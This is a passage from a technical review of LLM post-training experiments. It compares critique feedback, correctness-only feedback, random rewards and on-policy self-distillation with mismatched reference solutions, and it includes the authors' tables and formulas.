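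When a person or a stronger model judges every new response, the judgments can add knowledge that was missing from the starting data. An online method could then perform better because it received more information about the task.

Comparisons among online methods avoid much of this problem. Xiong and colleagues gave RAFT++ and GRPO the same number of prompts and four marked responses per prompt, so both methods queried the checker equally often in each round. Under this stricter control, GRPO led by 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama.

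## Text feedback cut to right or wrong, and rewards made random

A critique usually shows whether a response was right, so a student trained on critiques gets an outcome label along with the comments. To find out what the comments add, researchers can delete them, keep the label and repeat the training. They can also replace the label with a random one.

### Learning from a second attempt

Song and colleagues trained a student model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with critiques from Qwen3-235B, which has about 29 times as many parameters. The critic saw the problem and the student's solution but no reference answer. Its instructions were to write a critique of under 200 words that gave concrete hints and ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect. The student then saw its attempt and the critique, and wrote a new solution that mentioned neither. At test time the student got one attempt and no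 critique, so the critiques could help only if training with them improved its first attempts.

Their first method, self-distillation, trains the student to produce its second attempt $y_1$ when it sees only the original problem $x_0$. The update is

$$A(y_1)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0), \qquad A(y_1) = R(y_1) - \bar R_0,$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar R_0$ is the average reward of the group's first attempts. GRPO would normally subtract the average of the second attempts instead. But if critiques make 95 per cent of second attempts right, all eight in a group are right about two-thirds of the time, and subtracting their own average then leaves nothing to learn from. Measured against first attempts, of which perhaps one in eight was right, each of those revisions earns 0.875.

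The second method trains the student to predict the critic's comments on its own attempts, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts. A student that solves one problem in a thousand gets a useful reward about once in a thousand tries, but it gets a critique to predict after every failure. Song and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that predicting critiques changes parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect, but they do not prove that these changes improve accuracy.

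The table gives the percentage of problems the student solved on the first attempt, without a critique. In Knights and Knaves, the student works out who is lying. In Binary Matrix, it finds the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, and in Shortest Path, it finds a route through a grid with obstacles. The two MATH-500 rows show results from training on different sets of problems.

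| Test | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critique | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH-500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

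The two-attempt version of GRPO also included critiques, from the same critic and with the same rewards. On Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path, this version did no better on first attempts than GRPO without critiques, while self-distillation scored about 45 points higher. Both methods had access to the critic's knowledge, so the gap must come from how training used the critiques. On Binary Matrix, however, merely having critiques in the session raised first-attempt scores from 12.5 to 95.0 per cent, a large exception to Song and colleagues' conclusion that this is generally not enough.

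Second attempts help explain the pattern. Before training, a critique raised the student's score on MATH-500 from 37.6 to 58.3 per cent, but it did not improve the second attempt on Shortest Path. After two-attempt GRPO, the student solved 83.6 per cent of the Shortest Path grids with a critique and 38.4 per cent without one, so it had learned to follow critiques without learning to find routes. Song and colleagues observed that ordinary GRPO left the student answering "infeasible" for every grid, so the 38.4 per cent may largely reflect grids that had no route.

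### The same training without the comments

For the correctness-only control, Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence telling the student that its previous answer was correct or incorrect. They ran it with self-distillation and with two-attempt GRPO, on Knights and Knaves and on MATH-500. Full critiques did better in every comparison except two-attempt GRPO on Knights and Knaves, where neither kind of feedback had much effect on first attempts. The paper presents these results only as training curves, without final scores, so it is hard to say how much of the gain from full critiques remained with correctness-only feedback.

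Besides removing the comments, the control may make the right-or-wrong verdict uninformative. In the main experiments, a session ended if the first answer was right. If the control kept this rule, the verdict was always "incorrect", and the student learned from it only that it had to try again. The experiment would then come close to comparing a critique with a bare request to retry, although the training algorithm could still use the reward to distinguish right attempts from wrong ones.

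Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson (2024), in *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape*, ran a similar control on tasks with rules that a program can check, such as completing a sentence with exactly four words, the last of which must be "first". In their method, CORGI, the model makes up to four attempts, the program comments after each failure, and the best score becomes the reward. All the models received comments during testing. Llama 2, trained with CORGI on five tasks at once, had an average success rate of 74.6 per cent on those tasks, compared with 70.7 after reinforcement learning without comments and 68.8 with neither kind of training. On four tasks not used in training, the averages were 58.5 per cent with CORGI, 52.4 after reinforcement learning without comments and 55.4 with neither.

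The control replaced every comment with "Your output is incorrect. Please try again." Bezalel and colleagues tested it on one task, numerical planning, where the student has to meet exact word counts. The student did considerably worse than with full comments, but considerably better than an untrained Llama 2 that received the same sentence. Some of the benefit of training therefore did not depend on the comments' content. The results appear only as curves, as in the study by Song and colleagues.

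CORGI's comments on this task are unusual because they can be informative without revealing an answer. They might give the number of words the student wrote, or its last word. The student could in principle work this out from its own text, and the rule is already in the prompt. The comments' advantage over a bare "incorrect" is therefore good evidence that a diagnosis alone can help. But the control withheld the diagnosis during testing as well as training, so part of the drop may only mean that a model revises better when told what went wrong.

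Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, measured the effect of written feedback on a model that repairs a chatbot's bad replies. They used conversations in which people told the chatbot what was wrong with its replies. A separate model, the reply corrector, learned to turn each bad reply into a good one, and the corrected replies became training data for the chatbot. The researchers scored the corrector from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlapped with corrections that people had written. Removing the written feedback lowered the score from 20.2 to 18.4 on familiar topics and from 21.8 to 19.0 on new ones.

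The researchers did not retrain the chatbot with corrections made without the feedback. Leaving out the generated corrections lowered the chatbot's own score from 16.2 to 15.8 on familiar topics and from 18.5 to 17.9 on new ones, so the feedback's content probably contributed no more than this through the corrections. The feedback also helped in a simpler way, by showing whether a reply was satisfactory. A classifier that judged this was right 74.5 per cent of the time from the conversation and the reply alone, and 95.8 per cent when it could also read the person's next message. Much of the written feedback's value may therefore have come from the outcome label it revealed.

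### Diagnosis or answer

These controls show that the content of feedback matters, but not why. Cutting the feedback to "wrong" removes both diagnoses like "check the second product" and leaked steps like "17 × 4 is 68". Separating their effects requires checking the feedback for leaked answers.

The simplest check searches the feedback for the final answer. It would catch a critique that contains "408" but miss one that contains only "17 × 4 is 68". A language model judge can catch such indirect leaks if its instructions define a leak broadly enough. To measure how the leaks affect training, the experimenter also has to remove the leaking critiques, train again, and compare the result with a run with the same number of critiques removed at random.

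Song and colleagues did not report such an experiment, but they print three critiques, and two of them clearly leak the answer. One, for Shortest Path, lists every cell on a valid route from start to destination. The required answer, "right, down, down, down", never appears in the critique, so a search for that exact text would find nothing. The other corrects a sum in a competition problem and states the total, 56,841, which is the final answer. A search for "56841" would also fail unless it ignored the comma.

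The third critique, for Knights and Knaves, is closer to a diagnosis. According to the critique, the student assumed without proof that one character was truthful, and should test assumptions for contradictions. On its second attempt, the student gives the right roles for all five characters but doesn't derive them in its reasoning. It is hard to tell whether the student benefited from the diagnosis, used a hint about another character, or guessed correctly.

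The three examples show that a critic without an answer key can still supply answers when it is strong enough to solve the problem itself, but they were chosen for illustration and can't show how often answers leak. Leaked answers couldn't have helped directly at test time, because the test puzzles were new. They could have helped in training by letting the student write correct solutions it would never have found alone, which self-distillation then uses much like demonstrations. A student trained on Qwen3-235B's own solutions to the same problems would be a useful comparison, but Song and colleagues did not include one.

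In the chatbot study, leakage is almost unavoidable because the people who explained what was wrong also wrote the corrections. In the paper's example, a person complains that the bot changed the subject and suggests talking about fruit drinks, and the correction is a remark about watermelon in drinks. Shi and colleagues selected for this kind of overlap. They kept the roughly 62 per cent of generated corrections where the feedback was similar in meaning to the bot's next reply, because they considered such feedback easier to act on. A leakage filter would instead remove these cases. Their selection raised the chatbot's score on new topics from 18.0 to 18.5 but lowered it on familiar ones from 16.4 to 16.2, so the most revealing feedback was not consistently the most useful.

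Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic for programming problems with a method called CTRL, which rewards the critic when another model's revised program passes its tests. The critic also helped a stronger model than the one it had trained with. This counts against the view that critiques only pass on knowledge, since the critic could not simply hand down solutions from a more capable model. The critiques may still have carried information about the task, because a weaker model can notice a mistake that a stronger one overlooked, and this critic had learned from test results which comments lead to working programs. The stronger model used the critiques to revise its programs and was not trained on them.

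### A coin toss in place of the mark

Making rewards random removes the last piece of information, which is whether the answer was right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same problems, changing only the reward rule. The table shows the gain on MATH-500 under each rule, from a score of 49.4 per cent before this training.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain (points) |
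|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | It matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | It matches a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts something in an answer box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced 74 per cent of the gain from correct rewards, though they carry no information about the answer. Some of the other results are easier to explain. Rewarding incorrect answers can still reinforce mostly sound reasoning, because many of them are close to the right one. The student also has to state an answer that the checker can read to earn these rewards.

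A gain from random rewards suggests elicitation, because such rewards can't teach the student which answers are right. The improvement has to come from what was already in the model and the prompts, brought out by some side effect of training. Shao and colleagues identified one candidate in this model, its use of Python code. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained code, although it couldn't run any. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for those without. (One table in the paper gives 35.0 for the second figure, but only 28.0 fits the overall score.) Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 per cent.

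They then made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Without any training, this raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent, which is 70 per cent of the gain from random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same researchers report an even larger gain from a prompt unrelated to the task, which raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Because a prompt alone can raise the score this much, the score before training is a poor baseline for measuring what training taught.

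Code use does not explain all of the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers that had the required format and contained no code, the gain from format rewards disappeared. Under the same restriction, rewards for incorrect answers still worked, though less well on harder tests, and so did rewards for correct answers. Training on correct rewards also affected code use differently, raising it at first and then lowering it as the model became more accurate in ordinary language. The 7.7-point difference between the gains from correct and random rewards is not a reliable estimate of how much the model learned from correct answers, because the two models improved partly in different ways.

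### Results by model family

Outside the Qwen family, spurious rewards usually failed. OLMo2 models improved substantially with correct rewards, but their scores stayed fairly flat with the others. Llama models typically gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. Even within the Qwen family, random rewards worked more slowly on the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model.

The Python prompt shows why the families differ. It raised the smaller Qwen mathematics model's score from 36.2 to 60.4 per cent, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8 to 15.2 and that of Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, from 41.6 to 22.2. Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92 per cent of its answers but did much better without it. When training succeeded, 94 per cent of its gain came from problems on which it stopped using code. So the same rewards moved one model towards code and another towards ordinary reasoning, depending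 on which worked better for it.

### Clipping, memorised tests and low baselines

With random rewards, GRPO is as likely to lower the probability of a right answer as to raise it. On average, the pushes cancel. Shao and colleagues argue that a safeguard in the algorithm, called clipping, leaves a small bias. It stops rewarding any increase that takes a token beyond $1+\varepsilon$ times its previous probability:

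$$\pi_{\text{new}} \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\pi_{\text{old}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.75 has room to rise by 0.15, but one at 0.01 by only 0.002. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to do. For the student that computes 17 × 4 as 58 three times out of four, it would favour the wrong product. This would fit the uneven results, because reinforcing a tendency helps only if it leads to right answers. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a robust improvement, though some runs still improved by chance.

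Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same model and similar settings. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This size comparison is a weaker objection than the experiments, because under random rewards the ordinary part is noise that averages to zero, and a small but consistent bias could still add up over hundreds of steps.

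They propose that strong models gain because random labels do them less damage. In a group of $G$ responses with $n$ right ones, correct labels would give the right ones a total push of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

before rescaling, and random labels lose this amount on average. For 16 responses, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are. But the loss always equals the whole push, so the average push towards right answers is zero however strong the model is. The formula explains why the accuracy of strong models fluctuates less in training. It doesn't explain why accuracy should rise.

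Memorisation is another possible source of the gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises a contamination study that gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the problems from memory, and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8 per cent. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results on recent problems agree. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On AIME 2025, written after the models' training data ended, the rewards other than correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

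If random rewards help a model recall memorised answers, they still work by elicitation, but they elicit memory instead of reasoning. Memorised answers can't be the full explanation, because Shao and colleagues found that the model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in common test questions. Chen and colleagues also report gains outside the Qwen mathematics models. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training without clipping became unstable and accuracy collapsed. But they describe that model's base and teacher as contaminated too, so this result doesn't show whether random rewards elicit memory or reasoning.

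Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a simpler objection, that these studies measure gains from baselines that are too low. They argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. The large effect of an irrelevant prompt supports their objection. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues themselves stress that large gains from random rewards need not reflect real improvements in capability.

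### The same rewards for different students

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided contamination by generating new arithmetic problems. They also prove formally that a reward drawn independently of the problem, the response and the training history carries no information about correctness:

$$I(R_t; C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0.$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward, $C_t$ is whether the response is right, $X_t$ is the problem and $H_t$ is the history. Using a different answer key would not change any part of training.

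Mao and colleagues' clearest test used two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens of selected, more task-focused text. Each version generated a set of responses. The researchers assigned random rewards to the responses, then trained both versions on both sets. Each row of the table gives results from 16 runs.

| Responses written by | Student | Before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best run (%) |
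|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

Within each set, both students saw the same text and rewards, so the difference in their gains must come from the students. The number of wrong responses was also the same for both, which goes against the idea that strong models gain only because fewer of their own responses are wrong.

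The average gains are more trustworthy than the best of 16 runs, because picking the best run requires the test answers and so brings back the information that random rewards were meant to exclude. The effect also varied widely between runs and between versions of the model. When the later version trained on its own fresh responses, the average gain over eight runs was 26.8 points, but most of it came from four runs. Across twelve versions from the later stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points on average. This variation may be why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit for OLMo2, though they also used harder problems.

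Correct rewards worked from a much earlier point in the model's training. They raised the score of the version from the end of pretraining by an average of 79.5 points, from 2.5 per cent, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. A much earlier version gained almost nothing from either. The version from the end of pretraining probably had most of the necessary arithmetic already. Correct rewards can therefore supply information and still work largely by elicitation, because they show which of the model's existing habits to keep.

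Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt included an instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and end with a number in a set format, one version's score on real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as high as 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23 per cent. The prompt can steer training towards a useful kind of response even when the reward contains no information. Mao and colleagues accept, however, that the model may only have become more reliable at producing answers it could already give.

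Random rewards are most useful as a baseline for the model family under study. *Critique Fine-Tuning* and the study of critiques of a single problem both relied mainly on Qwen students and did not include this baseline. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which improved in Shao and colleagues' tests only when the reward was informative. Its gains from critiques are therefore less likely to be an effect that any training signal would produce, though the tests of random rewards covered mathematics and not the logic and grid puzzles on which critiques helped most.

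## Self-distillation with the wrong solution or none

Random rewards show what happens when an outcome label carries no information. On-policy self-distillation allows a similar test for demonstrations, because only the teacher's input includes the reference solution. An experimenter can replace that solution with one for a different problem, or remove it, without changing the student's input.

### How the method works

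OPSD needs a set of problems $x$, each with a reference solution $y^*$. In the version from *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the student first answers a problem without help, producing an attempt $\hat y$ of up to 1,024 tokens. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, then reads the problem, the reference solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing. At each position in the attempt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so does the student, which has only the problem and its own text so far. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the loss

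$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat y|}\sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, y^*, \hat y_{<n})\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid x, y^*, \hat y_{<n})}{p_S(v \mid x, \hat y_{<n})}.$$

The inner sum runs over all tokens $v$ and is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when teacher and student agree.

After "17 × 4 =", the student that usually computes 17 × 4 as 58 gives 58 a probability of 0.75 and 68 a probability of 0.25. A teacher with "17 × 4 = 68" in its context might give them 0.05 and 0.95. The token 68 then contributes $0.95\ln(0.95/0.25) = 1.27$ to the loss and 58 contributes −0.14, so the student can reduce the loss by making 68 more likely.

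The largest disagreements are usually over words such as "wait" and "therefore", not the mathematics. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* therefore caps each token's contribution at a small value $\tau$. Without the cap, the accuracy of its smallest student collapsed. However, a capped term is constant and has no gradient, so it doesn't train the student. With a typical cap of 0.05, the formula as written would discard the correction from 58 to 68, because 1.27 is far above the cap. *DualOPSD* (2026) reports that the cap removes about 56 per cent of the positive part of the loss for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

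### The original explanation

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* tested the method on Qwen3 models of three sizes, using problems from three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025). It reported Avg@12, the share of correct answers over twelve attempts at each problem, averaged across the competitions. OPSD raised this average from 61.8 to 64.8 for the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model, from 61.2 to 63.6 for the 4B model and from 37.1 to 43.4 for the 1.7B model. GRPO reached 64.0, 62.7 and 37.7, although it sampled eight much longer attempts per problem. SFT on the same reference solutions lowered all three averages.

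The paper compares the model to a pupil who gets a problem wrong, studies the correct solution and finds where the reasoning failed. It hypothesises that explaining a given solution is easier than finding one, so a model that has the solution can teach a copy of itself that doesn't have it. On this account, the gain comes from task information, which passes from the solution to the teacher's probabilities and then to the student.

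Comparisons with SFT and GRPO can't test this, because a solution in the teacher's prompt reveals the answer and is also an example of careful mathematical writing. It may also change the probability the teacher assigns to longer or shorter answers.

The teacher had another advantage over the student besides what it had read. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or respond directly (non-thinking mode). *Self-Distilled Reasoner* paired a thinking teacher with a non-thinking student because that combination worked best in early experiments.

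### A solution to another problem

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, gave the teacher a worked solution to a different mathematics problem and told it in the prompt that this was neither a solution nor a hint. They did not change the student's prompt, the frozen teacher or the loss. For the 1.7B model they kept the original method's thinking teacher and non-thinking student, but for the two larger models both teacher and student were non-thinking.

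On AIME 2024, the 8B model scored 28.5 before training, 45.0 after training with the correct solution and 55.8 with the other problem's solution. The table gives averages over the same three competitions as before. The 1.7B model starts higher than the larger models because Ichihara and colleagues evaluated it in thinking mode.

| Student | Untrained | Correct solution | Another problem's solution |
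|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 31.1 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7 | 23.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9 | 40.5 | 41.2 |

The mismatched solution did better in eight of the nine pairings of model and test, and practically tied in the ninth. Its lead on the 8B model is too large to be explained by randomness in sampling the answers, which adds an error of less than one point. But each condition had only one training run, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs.

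### Contexts that made the student worse

Ichihara and colleagues used the 4B model, with both teacher and student non-thinking, to find out what the teacher's extra text must contain.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 23.2 | 21.1 | 11.7 |
| Correct solution | 30.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5 | 30.6 | 16.1 |
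| One algebra problem and solution, always the same | 35.8 | 31.9 | 17.7 |
| The same algebra problem, solution containing an error | 36.0 | 34.9 | 18.0 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7 | 20.2 | 8.7 |
| Only the correct final answer | 18.7 | 17.9 | 9.2 |
| The sum 1 + 1, solved | 5.2 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Nothing | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The most informative success used a single algebra example. Its 204-token solution was the same for every training problem, so it can't have contained the answers or the many methods those problems required. The example worked just as well when its solution contained an error that changed the final answer. A 742-token version of the correct solution did slightly worse than the short one.

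The four failures show that the text still matters. Physics solutions left the student below its starting point on all three tests, and many of its answers became repetitive or lacked the required format. The physics examples also came from a different dataset and differed in other ways, so the subject may not have been the cause. A check within mathematics found little effect of topic. Students learning algebra did about as well on held-out algebra problems with geometry solutions in the teacher's prompt (59.1 per cent) as with algebra solutions (57.4), and algebra solutions did better when Ichihara and colleagues left out one borderline problem.

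With no extra text, the student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 23.2 to 1.2. This is strange because the teacher and student then have the same weights, mode and problem. They should make the same predictions for every token, so the loss should start at zero and the student should barely change.

The cap on the loss is a possible cause. It was 0.05 for the 1.7B model, 0.000001 for the 4B model, and a tenth of that for the 8B model. With caps this low, almost every token that the teacher rates higher than the student will hit the cap and drop out. Most of the remaining terms belong to tokens that the teacher rates lower, and the student reduces the loss by making those tokens more likely. Tiny numerical differences between teacher and student could then grow instead of shrinking. If this happened, the larger students were not simply imitating their teachers, and the context may have mattered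 partly because it affected which tokens stayed below the cap. This explanation is an inference from the formula, and repeating the controls with a higher cap would test it.

The results were also sensitive to the placement of the filler tokens that bring prompts in a batch to equal length. The original code put them between the prompt and the student's answer. When Ichihara and colleagues moved them to the start, the 4B student's AIME 2024 score with mismatched solutions rose from 31.5 to 41.1, while its score with correct solutions fell from 30.8 to 27.8. This widened the lead of mismatched solutions from 0.7 to 13.3 points. But a change unrelated to the content of any solution had shifted one score by almost ten points, more than most of the differences between the successful contexts in the table.

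### Correct, mismatched and missing references

Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, extended the test to science and varied the teacher's mode. They trained Qwen3 students on 10,000 mathematics problems or 10,000 science problems. The students used non-thinking mode in training and evaluation. Non-thinking teachers had either the correct reference or a mismatched one, and thinking teachers had either the correct reference or none.

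The mathematics column in the table gives the average score on MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 for the 8B students trained on mathematics. The other columns give scores for the 8B students trained on science. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and UGPhysics contains undergraduate physics problems.

| Teacher and reference | Mathematics | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | UGPhysics |
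|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 35.6 | 47.9 | 66.1 | 12.6 |
| Non-thinking, correct | 59.5 | 49.7 | 64.0 | 13.4 |
| Non-thinking, mismatched | 67.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 | 12.7 |
| Thinking, correct | 59.4 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 27.1 |
| Thinking, none | 60.3 | 53.5 | 69.8 | 27.2 |

In mathematics, the mismatched reference again led to higher scores than the correct one. The differences on AIME 2025 (12.5 points) and HMMT 2025 (11.7) were statistically significant, but each condition again had only one training run. In science, a non-thinking teacher brought little or no improvement with either reference. A thinking teacher improved every science score and more than doubled the UGPhysics score, and the gains were just as large without a reference.

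Not all rows are comparable, because their decoding settings differ. Students with a non-thinking teacher answered the test questions under a repetition penalty of 1.3, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. The untrained model and the students of thinking teachers had no penalty (a setting of 1.0). A penalty could help considerably if it stops a model from getting stuck in loops. The rise from 35.6 to 67.6 therefore includes a change in decoding as well as the effect of training, and the lead of 67.6 over 60.3 isn't evidence that non-thinking teachers are better. The difference in settings doesn't affect the comparisons of a correct reference with a mismatched one or with none.

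For smaller students with a thinking teacher, the correct reference did help in mathematics.

| Student | Untrained | Thinking teacher, no reference | Thinking teacher, correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.6 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.2 | 48.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.3 | 32.0 | 36.1 |

The reference accounts for about two-fifths of the gain at 4B and at 1.7B, and for none of it at 8B. A larger model may be able to judge the student's attempt well enough without the reference. The pattern did not hold in science, where removing the reference did no harm at 4B and raised all three scores at 1.7B.

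Even the benefit at 4B may not come from the solution's content. The prompt with the reference also told the teacher to explore different approaches and not to "be afraid to backtrack or reconsider", while the teacher without a reference received only the student's shorter prompt. The experiment didn't include a thinking teacher with a mismatched reference, which would have separated the effect of the solution from that of the instruction.

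### Splitting the teacher's signal

Test scores can't show what a student took from its teacher, so Shrestha and Tessier also compared the models' probabilities. They adapted an idea from *Purified OPSD* (2026), a variant of the method that tries to remove the part of the teacher's signal that is useful only to someone who can see the reference. Let $T$ be the teacher's probabilities with the reference, $N$ the same teacher's probabilities without it, and $S$ the student's. Then

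$$\log T - \log S = (\log T - \log N) + (\log N - \log S).$$

The first bracket, the reference part, is the change from showing the teacher the solution. The second, the recovery part, is the gap between the student and a teacher that has seen only the problem. With a thinking teacher, this gap is the difference between the model's two modes.

Suppose the student gives 68 a probability of 0.25, a thinking teacher without the solution gives it 0.60, and the same teacher with the solution gives it 0.95. The total signal for that token is $\log_2(0.95/0.25) = 1.93$ bits, of which 0.66 come from the reference and 1.26 from recovery, allowing for rounding. In this example, about two-thirds of the signal towards the right product would remain if the teacher did not see the solution.

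At the start of training, the reference part accounted for 46 per cent of the 8B thinking teacher's signal in mathematics and 39 per cent in science, measured by how far it pointed in the same direction as the whole signal. The solution therefore changed the teacher's scores substantially, but it made no consistent difference to the student's results.

Shrestha and Tessier then compared the change in the student's probabilities during training with the recovery part and the reference part. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For the 8B student in mathematics, the similarity was 0.60 with the recovery part and 0.38 with the reference part. In science, the figures were 0.78 and 0.30. This looks like good evidence that the student was mainly recovering its own thinking mode.

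Their control weakens that conclusion. They kept the student's text but gave the teacher a different problem, with that problem's reference where one was needed, and recomputed both parts. In mathematics, similarity with the reference part fell only to about 0.33, and similarity with the recovery part rose to about 0.67. Most of the agreement was therefore not specific to the problem. It could reflect a general shift in style, such as a greater tendency to continue reasoning, which a teacher in thinking mode would favour on any problem.

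A closer match with the correct reference didn't predict a benefit from it either. The match exceeded its control by the most, about 0.4, for the 1.7B student in science, but that student did better without the reference.

### A thinking teacher and a student that answers directly

The difference in modes could simply explain many of these gains. Shrestha and Tessier's untrained 8B model averaged 19.3 on the three competitions in non-thinking mode and 62.5 in thinking mode. The weights are identical in both modes, so the gap does not come from new knowledge. Their best student, the one with mismatched references, averaged 58.6 in non-thinking mode, slightly below the untrained model's score in thinking mode. When tested in thinking mode, the thinking teachers' students averaged 64.5 with the reference and 64.4 without it. The apparent 30-point improvement shrank to about two points, and the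 reference made almost no difference.

Ichihara and colleagues found the same thing when they varied the teacher for a 1.7B model. With a thinking teacher that saw only the problem, the student averaged 41.0 on the three competitions, against 40.5 with the correct solution and 36.9 before training. Giving the teacher the final answer along with the problem slightly reduced the gain. OPSD gave no benefit on AIME 2024 when teacher and student were both in thinking mode, even though the teacher had the correct solution. The student scored 49.2, compared with 49.9 before training and 55.4 with the usual mismatch of modes.

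*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) used three training runs per condition and separately varied whether the teacher, the student and the final test used thinking mode. Standard OPSD brought no lasting improvement at any model size when all three used the same mode. The largest lasting gains, at 4B and 8B, came from a thinking teacher, a non-thinking student and a non-thinking test. After 100 training steps in this setup, students whose teacher saw only the problem scored higher than those whose teacher had the solution, by 15.2 points at 4B and 8.6 at 8B. At 1.7B the lead was 1.4 points, too small to be reliable. Qiu and Agarwal call this pattern reasoning arbitrage, because training moves ability from the model's thinking mode to its non-thinking mode, which takes less compute.

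Their 4B result contradicts that of Shrestha and Tessier, who found a nine-point advantage for the correct reference with the same model and the same pairing of modes. The studies used different training problems, prompts and methods of choosing checkpoints. Qiu and Agarwal always compared students after 100 steps, whereas Shrestha and Tessier picked the best checkpoint for each condition. This difference could matter a great deal, because a solution may speed up early learning and then do harm. In Qiu and Agarwal's runs, the solution gave an advantage of one to two points at step 20 but a disadvantage by step 100.

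Qiu and Agarwal also tested the analogy of a pupil who learns from a correct solution. They selected problems that the 8B model had failed in all twelve screening attempts, and asked the teacher to solve them in thinking mode. It solved 58.6 per cent with the correct solution, 1.4 per cent with another problem's solution and none with only the problem. The teacher could clearly use the correct solution, but when asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, it recognised only 13 to 25.5 per cent of the wrong ones, even with the solution available. The original explanation relies on the teacher finding the student's mistake, but the teacher could reach the right answer without doing so.

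Recovering the thinking mode doesn't explain everything, though. The 4B and 8B students of Ichihara and colleagues had non-thinking teachers, and so did Shrestha and Tessier's best mathematics student. On the text used for the measurements, that mathematics student's probabilities moved away from those of the thinking mode. Its accuracy may have risen for another reason, such as longer answers, fewer unfinished ones or the repetition penalty. Length may also have helped Ichihara and colleagues' 8B student. Training it with mismatched solutions gave better results than training it with correct ones only when it had a larger token budget, and not when its answers were cut short. But their 4B student improved with mismatched solutions while using fewer tokens than its counterpart trained with correct ones.

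*Learning from Think-Mode Advantage via On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a later paper, uses the difference in modes deliberately. It trains a non-thinking student on the scores of a teacher that can read a prewritten thinking trace.

### What a mismatched solution can show

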